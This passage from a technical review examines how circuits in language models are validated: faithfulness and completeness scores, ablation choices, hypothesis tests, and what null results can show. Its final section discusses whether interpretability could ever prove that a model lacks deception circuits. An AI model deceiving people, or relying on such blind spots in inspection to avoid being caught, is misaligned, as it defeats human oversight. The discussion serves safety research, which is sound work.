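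Suppose six components contribute −2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1 to a total of 4. A method that ranks them by absolute size adds the harmful component first, so its first circuit has a faithfulness of −2/4 = −0.5. Across its circuits of one to six components, the average distance between faithfulness and 1 is 0.69. If the method instead adds the harmful component last, the average distance is 0.27. The second ranking gets the better (lower) CMD even though it ranks the component with the largest effect last.

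### Completeness by removal

Because a full subset search is impractical, many studies use a cheaper test. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. Chen and colleagues use this definition, citing concerns that testing too few subsets makes the original score unreliable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

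$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate component ablated. Despite the name, lower is better. A perfect circuit scores 0, because removing it does as much damage as removing everything.

Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons came close to the ideal values of 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The circuits included only MLP neurons, so the scores do not show which attention heads the model needs.

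The removal test is the case of the subset test where $K$ is the whole circuit. Removing $K$ then leaves nothing of the circuit, so the incompleteness score is the difference between $F(M \setminus C)$ and $F(\varnothing)$. Faithfulness is the case where $K$ is empty. A circuit can pass both tests and still fail when $K$ contains only part of the circuit.

For example, suppose a model answers correctly if component $n$ is present along with either $a$ or $b$. A researcher finds the circuit $\{n, a\}$ and misses $b$. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the results are:

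| Removed from both | Circuit $\{n, a\}$ | Full model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $n$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $n$ and $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the faithfulness test and the last is the removal test. The circuit passes both, and the missing component shows up only in the second row. The IOI circuit has a similar structure, where the S-inhibition heads correspond to $n$, the name movers to $a$ and the backups to $b$. Removing the naive circuit also removes the S-inhibition heads, and without them the backups probably can't pick the right name. The naive circuit could therefore pass a removal test even though it contains no backups.

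A circuit can also pass the removal test without being able to do the task. If a model needs both of two components, removing either one stops the behaviour, so a circuit with only one of them scores a perfect 0. That circuit fails the original completeness criterion because it is unfaithful. Chen and colleagues show that, for gates that feed the output directly, the smallest circuit that passes the removal test needs every connection to each OR gate but only one to each AND gate. The smallest faithful circuit needs the reverse.

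### How ablation choices change the score

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. They mean-ablated whole heads and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues varied these choices while keeping the circuit the same.

Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100% when token positions were kept separate. This result is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular positions, so this version tests their hypothesis most directly. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from a single other prompt instead of an average, and again when they ablated the excluded parts at every position.

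Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that tests can overstate a circuit's performance. Most studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, so a circuit can benefit from connections that the search never identified. Testing only the selected connections is stricter in principle, but it did not always lower the score in the IOI results.

The IOI score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%. They suggest that an average over a few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while an average over many prompts mainly erases information.

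A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and computing the percentages first gives a substantially higher score for the IOI circuit.

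Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. Such outliers can occur when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while scoring too high on some prompts and too low on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

A close match between a circuit and the model on one prompt is weak evidence that the circuit is accurate. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a circuit that differs greatly from the model overall but happens to agree with it at one input. Adding correct connections to such a circuit can worsen the match at that input while making the circuit as a whole more accurate.

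The choice of ablation also affects what a search leaves out. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained to have few connections, reports that mean ablation produced much more complete circuits than activation patching. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores, but the circuits were unsatisfying. One likely reason is that patching misses components whose output is the same on both prompts.

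### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A score such as 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests with explicit thresholds:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. The researchers allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
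- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score should have no statistical relation to the intact model's score across prompts.
- Minimality: removing any connection should do more damage than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

The independence test is stricter than checking whether average performance falls to zero. With the circuit removed, the model could average zero and still do slightly better on the prompts where the intact model does well, which would mean that relevant information remains outside the circuit.

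Two circuits compiled into small transformers from known programs passed all three tests (equivalence, independence and minimality). An induction circuit from a toy model passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit failed all three, and its failure on independence is further evidence that it leaves something out. The researchers did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference, so passing them is weaker evidence than failing them.

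Although the IOI circuit failed these strict tests, it was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even ones 90% as large as the model. A random circuit of that size can still lack connections that the task needs.

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters, because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested each head after removing others chosen to expose its role, while Shi and colleagues tested connections in the otherwise intact circuit. If one connection duplicates another, removing it from the intact circuit can have little effect even if the model uses both. Pruning all the connections that seem unnecessary by this test could therefore make a circuit less complete.

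Shi and colleagues found a problem with judging circuits by removal. When they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. The score with everything removed is therefore not always the lowest possible, and they conclude that the effect of removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

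### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, tests whether choosing by faithfulness picks the better circuit. The researchers compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by its KL divergence from the model's predictions on one set of prompts, then checked how often it gave the model's answer on other prompts. For the year-completion task, they counted any valid answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second check.

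Candidate circuits were first made without a discovery method, by swapping parts of known circuits for other parts of the model. For IOI, ranking by faithfulness put 6.1% of the pairs in the wrong order when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other prompts, 24.7% with mean ablation and 19.5% with zero ablation.

They then tested circuits from four automated methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. Ablating with activations from other prompts gave a misranking rate between 13.2% and 24.4%, depending on the method. The largest errors occurred with zero ablation and circuits from Edge-SP, a mask-learning method. In that setting, faithfulness misranked 42.9% of the pairs, and the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs did worse on the second check by an average of 11.75 percentage points. With activations from other prompts, this average gap was at most 2 points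 for all four methods.

The researchers attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs of the components that remain, and one circuit may perform better on the altered inputs than another without being closer to the model's normal computation. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on prompts they had not used to choose the signals. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so the result shows that context distortion can cause misranking, but not what share of misranking it causes.

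The second check doesn't directly measure completeness either. It also uses ablated circuits, and a circuit that lacks a backup head could agree with the model on every prompt.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass a removal test because its components are essential to everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They took the highest-scoring 10% of components for each prompt, then defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of its prompts.

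They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit and then the circuits of the other tasks, and compared the average losses in accuracy. With EAP-IG as the search method, the results were:

| Components | Consistency (median) | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
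| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of heads and whole layers are consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Most of the overlap between circuits seems to come from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP layers.

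Neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to their tasks, but a typical one leaves out about 96% of the neurons selected for each prompt. Some of these neurons may be noise from the scoring method and others may matter only for particular prompts, and the consistency score does not distinguish between them. The specificity result did not hold for IOI, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

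The search method also made a large difference. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP, another gradient-based method, found circuits of heads and layers that shared only 23% of their combined components. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%. A component's absence from a circuit may therefore depend more on the search method than on the task.

### What a high score rules out

High faithfulness shows that the circuit can produce roughly the model's average score on the tested prompts under the chosen ablation. It does not show that the intact model gets its score in the same way, because the model may also use a second mechanism, or the circuit may leave out helpful and harmful components whose effects cancel.

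If removing the circuit also eliminates the behaviour, the model has no other route that avoids all of the circuit's components. It may still have alternatives that share a component with the circuit, like $b$ in the example above. A low incompleteness score rules out such an alternative only if one of the tested sets would have revealed it. For the IOI circuit, the greedy search found a mismatch that random sets and whole classes did not reveal.

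## What a null result does and does not show

Suppose a researcher patches one head of GPT-2 small and the logit difference barely moves. The researcher could then make any of four claims, each stronger than the one above it:

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The experiment detected no effect | A description of the intervention, the prompts, the score and the threshold |
| Any effect is smaller than a stated size in this test | An intervention that works, a score that can move, and an interval that excludes larger effects |
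| The model does not use the component for this task | Similar bounds with other replacements and prompts, and with possible substitutes removed |
| The model lacks the mechanism | Evidence about every component that could implement it, on inputs that would call on it |

These claims are easy to confuse, because a phrase such as "the head has no effect" fits the first three. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a strict rule. A positive result counts as evidence only if it beats a suitable control. A negative result supports only the verdict "not established", and only for the site, score and intervention strength tested.

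Even a very precise null result can apply narrowly. In the same study, language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models use the hint again when they explain their answers. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear readout from one layer could recover which option the hint named ($R^2$ of 0.94). Erasing the corresponding direction at one token changed the prediction for the first word of the explanation by 0.0000, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself.

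The 95% interval ran from −0.0029 to 0.0030, so this edit's effect is at most about 0.3% of the hint's effect. The model could still reuse the hint through another direction, a nonlinear encoding, or components the test did not cover.

### Whether the experiment could have found an effect

A null result means little if the code did not carry out the intended intervention. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes such an error in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer concatenates the outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies them by one output matrix, which mixes all 12 into every output channel. The program zeroed a head-sized slice of the channels after this multiplication, so it removed a little of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. It should have zeroed the slice just before the multiplication,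 when each slice still holds the output of a single head.

Huang compared the misplaced and correct versions of the ablation on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects of the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. With the misplaced version, a researcher could record a null result for an important head without having ablated it. To guard against this, Huang's code automatically checks that the intervention zeroes only the requested head's slice and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly.

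The score must also be able to change when a component is ablated. GPT-2 small got 0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5% right on the copying task, where an ablation could lower accuracy only by changing which word the model ranked first. The average log-probability of the correct word on that task was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Removing a head could therefore make the correct word much less probable without causing a single error. Log-probability can show such changes both when accuracy is near 100% and when it is 0%.

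Generated text can hide effects in the same way. If a model always outputs its most probable next token, an intervention can shift the probabilities without changing the text, as long as the same token remains most probable at each step. Eftekharizadeh therefore does not accept unchanged text as evidence that the intervention did nothing.

### Positive and matched controls

A positive control applies the test to something that should have an effect, to see how often the test finds it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used one to interpret failures in a study of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia language models. Each feature was unusually active before a particular word. The researchers checked whether removing the feature harmed the prediction of that word more than other predictions. It did for 45% of 405 features.

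The other 55% of the features may have lacked the effect, or the test may have missed it. As positive controls, the researchers removed the directions along which a word's logit changes fastest. In the two configurations that used Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions, compared with 40% of the features. If the features' effects are as easy to detect as the controls', about 44% of the features have the effect (0.40/0.90), so poor sensitivity explains few of the failures. The true share could be higher, because the researchers chose control directions that should have a strong influence, which makes their effects easier to detect.

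In the two configurations that used Pythia-410M, removing the control directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the controls could not validate the test. This makes a feature's failure on the test harder to interpret in those configurations.

The researchers also checked whether removing any active feature would produce the same result. They paired each feature with matched controls, which were active about as often and as strongly but belonged to different words. Only 0.5% of the controls passed the removal test, so it rarely gives a false positive. In a second test, the researchers switched features on where they are normally silent. Of the features, 65% passed this test and 70% passed at least one of the two. Nearly half of the features that failed the removal test passed the second one.

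Huang compared selected heads with matched controls. The five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying prompts lowered the log-probability on the other half by an average of 0.412 nats. Random sets of five heads lowered it by an average of 0.029 nats, and random sets from the same layers by 0.051. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind lowered it as much as the five selected heads did.

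Huang then tested whether the five heads matter more for copying than for addition. Their advantage over random heads was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). This second null result does not show that the heads are equally important for both tasks. A head outside the top five may also still play a part in copying. The copying task is a standard example of induction, yet the top five include none of the induction heads from the IOI circuit, and four of the five are in the first two layers.

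#### Controls of the same size

An ablation removes information and also disturbs the residual stream, which can do damage by itself. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated these effects in a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which also move information between parts of an image. They replaced each block's output with its mean, then repeated the test with a disturbance of exactly the same size but with shuffled channels. If both do the same damage, the damage does not depend on what the block computed.

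In the smallest model, the effects of the two kinds of damage on accuracy differed by an average of only 0.016 percentage points. To check that the comparison could detect a difference, Kousar and Zia ran it on two classifiers that use only attention. They found a reliable difference in seven of the 12 layers of DeiT-Small and eight of the 12 blocks of Swin-T, but in only one of the 12 blocks of the small MambaVision model.

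These detection rates show that the test works, but they exaggerate the contrast between the models. Removing one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 points in the small MambaVision model, 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. If removing a block does little damage, the difference between real and shuffled damage cannot be large. The content-dependent share of the damage was 0.20 in the small MambaVision model, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. A positive control with much larger effects than the component under test can therefore make a null result look more informative than it is.

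### How many prompts a test needs

Even with a working intervention and a suitable score, variation between prompts can hide a real effect. Let $s$ be the standard deviation across prompts of the change that a patch causes. The average over $n$ prompts then has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level calls a result significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to pass this threshold, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. The smallest effect $d$ that the test detects with 80% power, and the number of prompts needed to detect it, are therefore

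$$d = \frac{2.8\, s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{2.8\, s}{d}\right)^2$$

Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, but they do not report $s$ for their patches. If $s$ was 0.5 logits, they could detect an effect of about 0.10 logits with 200 pairs, or 2.8% of the normal logit difference of 3.56. If $s$ was 1 logit, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.20 logits. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs, so detecting an effect of 1% of the normal logit difference with $s = 0.5$ would take about 1,550 pairs.

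The prompts also come from only 15 templates, and prompts from the same template may produce similar responses. If responses within a template had a correlation of 0.2, the 200 prompts would provide about as much information about new templates as 58 independent prompts, and the smallest detectable effect would rise from 2.8% to 5.2%.

A search over 144 heads and three inputs also involves 432 tests, about 22 of which would look significant by chance even if no head had any effect. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 432, prevents most such errors but raises the smallest detectable effect from 2.8% to about 4.7%. The test then detects an effect of 0.10 logits only about 15% of the time, compared with 80% without the correction. The correction therefore makes positive findings more trustworthy but null findings less informative. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026),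 a review of open problems in that field, calls on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for circuit validation, where researchers may screen thousands of neurons.

These calculations assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. Someone who stops once the running average looks close to zero can report an interval that is too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops, even if earlier results guided the choice of later interventions. The method requires the researcher to state which prompts and interventions the average covers. Asiaee applied it to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, among other examples, and found that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods.

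### Arguing that an effect is small

In an ordinary significance test, the researcher tries to reject the hypothesis that there is no effect. Failing to reject this hypothesis does not support it, because a small or noisy study rarely rejects anything. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the equivalence test, in which the researcher instead tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect, in either direction, is at least as large as the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher states and justifies this margin before seeing the data.

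The researcher can reject this hypothesis at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

Suppose a patch lowers the logit difference by 0.02 on average, again with $s = 0.5$ and 200 prompts. The result is null because the 90% interval, from a rise of 0.04 to a fall of 0.08, includes zero. The researcher can conclude that the effect is smaller than 0.10 logits, but not that it is smaller than 0.07, the 2% cut-off for the backup name movers.

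The margin needs a justification. Kousar and Zia chose 0.10 percentage points after a pilot run and before the main one, partly because results from different shuffles of the same block varied by 0.10 to 0.24 points. Their 90% interval for the smallest model ran from −0.044 to 0.016, well within the margin.

Researchers who did not set a margin in advance can still report which effect sizes their data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, calls these limits exclusion bounds. For one null result from 128 cases, the estimate was −0.088 standard deviations and the 95% interval included zero, but the data excluded only effects of 0.174 standard deviations or more. In another comparison the bound was 0.427, and the researchers describe that result as inconclusive rather than null.

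### AtP*'s bound on missed effects

Kramár and colleagues use the same reversal to ask whether their gradient method, AtP*, has missed anything important. They patch the components with the highest estimates one at a time. For all the others, they take as the hypothesis to reject that at least one has an effect of size $\theta$ or more. The data come from patching random subsets:

1. Draw a pair of prompts, and select each component with probability $p$.
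2. Patch all the selected components at once and record the change in the score.
3. Repeat this many times. For each component $n$, let $\bar i_+$ be the average change when the subset included it and $\bar i_-$ the average when it did not.

The difference between the two averages estimates the component's effect, and the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

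where SE is the standard error of the difference. Every draw provides information about every component, so the researchers do not need separate runs for each one.

Suppose the average change is −0.31 with a component and −0.25 without it, and the standard error is 0.02. The estimated effect is 0.06. For $\theta = 0.10$, $t$ is 2, which is enough to reject an effect that large. The smallest $\theta$ that the test rejects with 95% confidence is about 0.093, which is the upper bound on the component's effect.

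To claim that no remaining component has a large effect, Kramár and colleagues require the test to reject the hypothesis of a large effect for each one. This needs no correction for the number of tests, because if the claim is false, at least one component has a large effect, and the test wrongly rejects that hypothesis for that component at most 5% of the time. But the group's bound is the highest bound of any component, so a single noisy estimate can make it loose.

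"AtP*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" reports bounds on the effects of components outside the 1,024 that AtP* ranked highest. For a single pair of prompts, the largest missed effect turned up fairly early in the sampling. For a set of prompts with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling with more samples.

The method assumes that patching a set of components changes the score by approximately the sum of their separate effects. Backup components violate this assumption. Suppose patching both a primary component and its backup lowers the score by 1, while patching only one of them does not change it. A random subset that includes the backup also includes the primary with probability $p$, so the score falls by $p$ on average. If the subset leaves out the backup, the score does not fall. The estimated effect of the backup is therefore $p$,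 and the same argument gives $p$ for the primary.

If $p$ is 0.01, the effects of both components can fall below a bound of 0.02, even though the behaviour depends entirely on the two of them together. The bound still holds for patching either one alone. A larger $p$ would make the pair easier to detect, but it would also patch a large share of the model at once and disrupt much else.

### How much a null result should change a belief

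The weight of a null result depends on the test's power and on how likely an effect was beforehand. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of an effect large enough for the stated power to apply. With a 5% false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{effect} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{(1 - \text{power})\,\pi}{(1 - \text{power})\,\pi + 0.95\,(1 - \pi)}$$

| Power | Chance of an effect after a null, from 50% | Chance of an effect after a null, from 90% |
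|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 50% | 34% | 83% |
| 10% | 49% | 90% |

A null result is almost no evidence against an effect if the test had 10% power. At 80% power it is useful evidence, but a researcher who had good reason to expect an effect should still think there probably is one.

Power calculated from the number of prompts accounts only for random variation. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the test cannot detect the effect, because the hook is in the wrong place, the prompts share the relevant information, or another component compensates. A nominal power of 80% then falls to about 58%. If the effect was as likely to exist as not before the test, the probability that it exists after a null result is 31% rather than 17%.

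Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions do not share the same fault. Null results from two independent tests with 80% power would reduce the probability that an effect exists from 50% to about 4%. If both tests use the same prompts and those prompts hide the effect, the second test adds almost no evidence.

### From a small effect to an unused component

A tight bound on one component's effect does not show that the model can always do without it. When Kousar and Zia removed single attention blocks, the effect on accuracy was equivalent to that of shuffled disturbances within 0.10 percentage points. When they removed all six attention blocks of the same model together, the loss of accuracy was 6.96 times the sum of the separate losses. It was also 12.77 points larger than the loss from shuffled disturbances of the same size, even when the shuffling kept the disturbances aligned across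 blocks. Testing the blocks one at a time did not reveal how much their computations matter.

To argue that a model does not use a component, researchers need to test it alongside its possible substitutes. They can remove a suspected backup first, or ablate whole groups and then add components back. They also need to vary the prompts and replacement values, since each choice can hide a different contribution. The claim becomes more credible with every serious attempt that fails to refute it, but a finite set of tests cannot cover every combination. Researchers can skip the statistical argument only when the architecture blocks the route, as it does from a later token to an earlier one.

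#### From an unused component to a missing mechanism

A component can have no effect on a task because nothing in the prompt activates it. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gives an example from Gemma 2-2B. The model must complete a pattern of three arbitrary tokens using a rule that repeats either the first token (ABA) or the second (ABB). With ten examples in the prompt, the model follows the rule 99% of the time. With no examples, it follows the ABA rule 1% of the time, as expected, because nothing in the prompt indicates which rule applies.

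Ablating the relevant heads on prompts without examples would barely reduce accuracy, because it is already near zero. But when Wessel patched in the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads from a run with ten ABA examples, accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 1% to 56%. Patching random heads outside the circuit left accuracy below 1%. On the same prompt, the model predicted the first token when given activations from ABA examples and the second token when given activations from ABB examples.

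The patch brings in some of the answer along with the rule, so 56% overstates what the unprompted model could compute. But patching only the nine heads that retrieve the answer raised accuracy to only 18%, so the imported answer does not explain the whole effect. In a separate test, Wessel added a single vector that represents the rule, and accuracy rose to 86%. It fell to 13% when Wessel also ablated the retrieval heads. So the later part of the mechanism was present in the weights and lacked only its input.

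To show that a model lacks a mechanism, researchers would have to rule out that the mechanism is present but dormant. They would have to search for inputs, activations or further training that switch it on, and explain why finding none is informative. As a positive control, they could run the same search on a model in which they had deliberately hidden a similar mechanism.

### The IOI null result on induction-head queries

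Wang and colleagues report the null result for the induction heads' queries in one sentence of an appendix, without an effect size. Path patching could probably have found a large effect, because it found the previous-token heads through the induction heads' keys and the S-inhibition heads through the name movers' queries. These two results are positive controls, although neither tests the induction heads' queries directly. A better control would be to replace those queries entirely and check that the heads stop attending to S1+1.

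The test may have missed small effects. The last induction head, 6.9, has 72 heads in earlier layers. With a correction for 72 tests, the smallest detectable effect is 0.15 logits, or 4.2% of the normal score, if $s$ is again 0.5. An effect on the queries also has to pass through the induction heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers before it reaches the score. If the induction heads supply 30% of the logit difference and the query route supplies a tenth of that, removing the route would lower the logit difference by 3%. The corrected test would detect that drop only about 36% of the time.

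The choice of prompts is a smaller concern, because the three-name prompts should remove any pointer to an earlier copy of the name. But the other routes remained intact, so the model may still use the query route. The strongest claim, that GPT-2 lacks query-based induction, conflicts with the evidence from Olsson and colleagues that prompted the test. A reader who thought an effect was 90% likely based on that evidence, and that the test had 50% power, should still think it 83% likely after the null result.

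The published evidence supports this sentence:

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced one earlier head's direct contribution to the induction heads' queries at S2, leaving the keys and the other heads' direct contributions intact. Over more than 200 pairs of IOI and three-name prompts, the average logit difference did not change by an amount they considered significant. The size of effect that this result excludes is unknown.

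Researchers could replace the last clause with a number by rerunning the experiment and reporting an interval for each head. With 72 heads and 200 pairs of prompts, this would take about 29,000 runs of a small model. To find out whether the model uses the query route at all, they would also have to patch the queries with the key-based route and the duplicate-token heads disabled.

### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism

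The same problem arises when researchers want to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he hopes that looking inside models could reveal what dangerous knowledge they have. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a response to Amodei's essay, Nanda (2025) argues that rigorously proving that a model has no deception circuits "seems incredibly hard", because researchers could simply have missed one. One commenter replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another objected that no existing explanation accounts for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addresses. Nanda mainly doubted that such understanding is achievable in practice, and added that a supposedly understood part could still contain behaviour nobody had recognised. A third commenter argued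 that a complete inventory is unnecessary, because it is enough to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That would be easier, but a low reading would still need a positive control to show that the measurement can detect deception when it is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable estimates from circuit discovery can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely.
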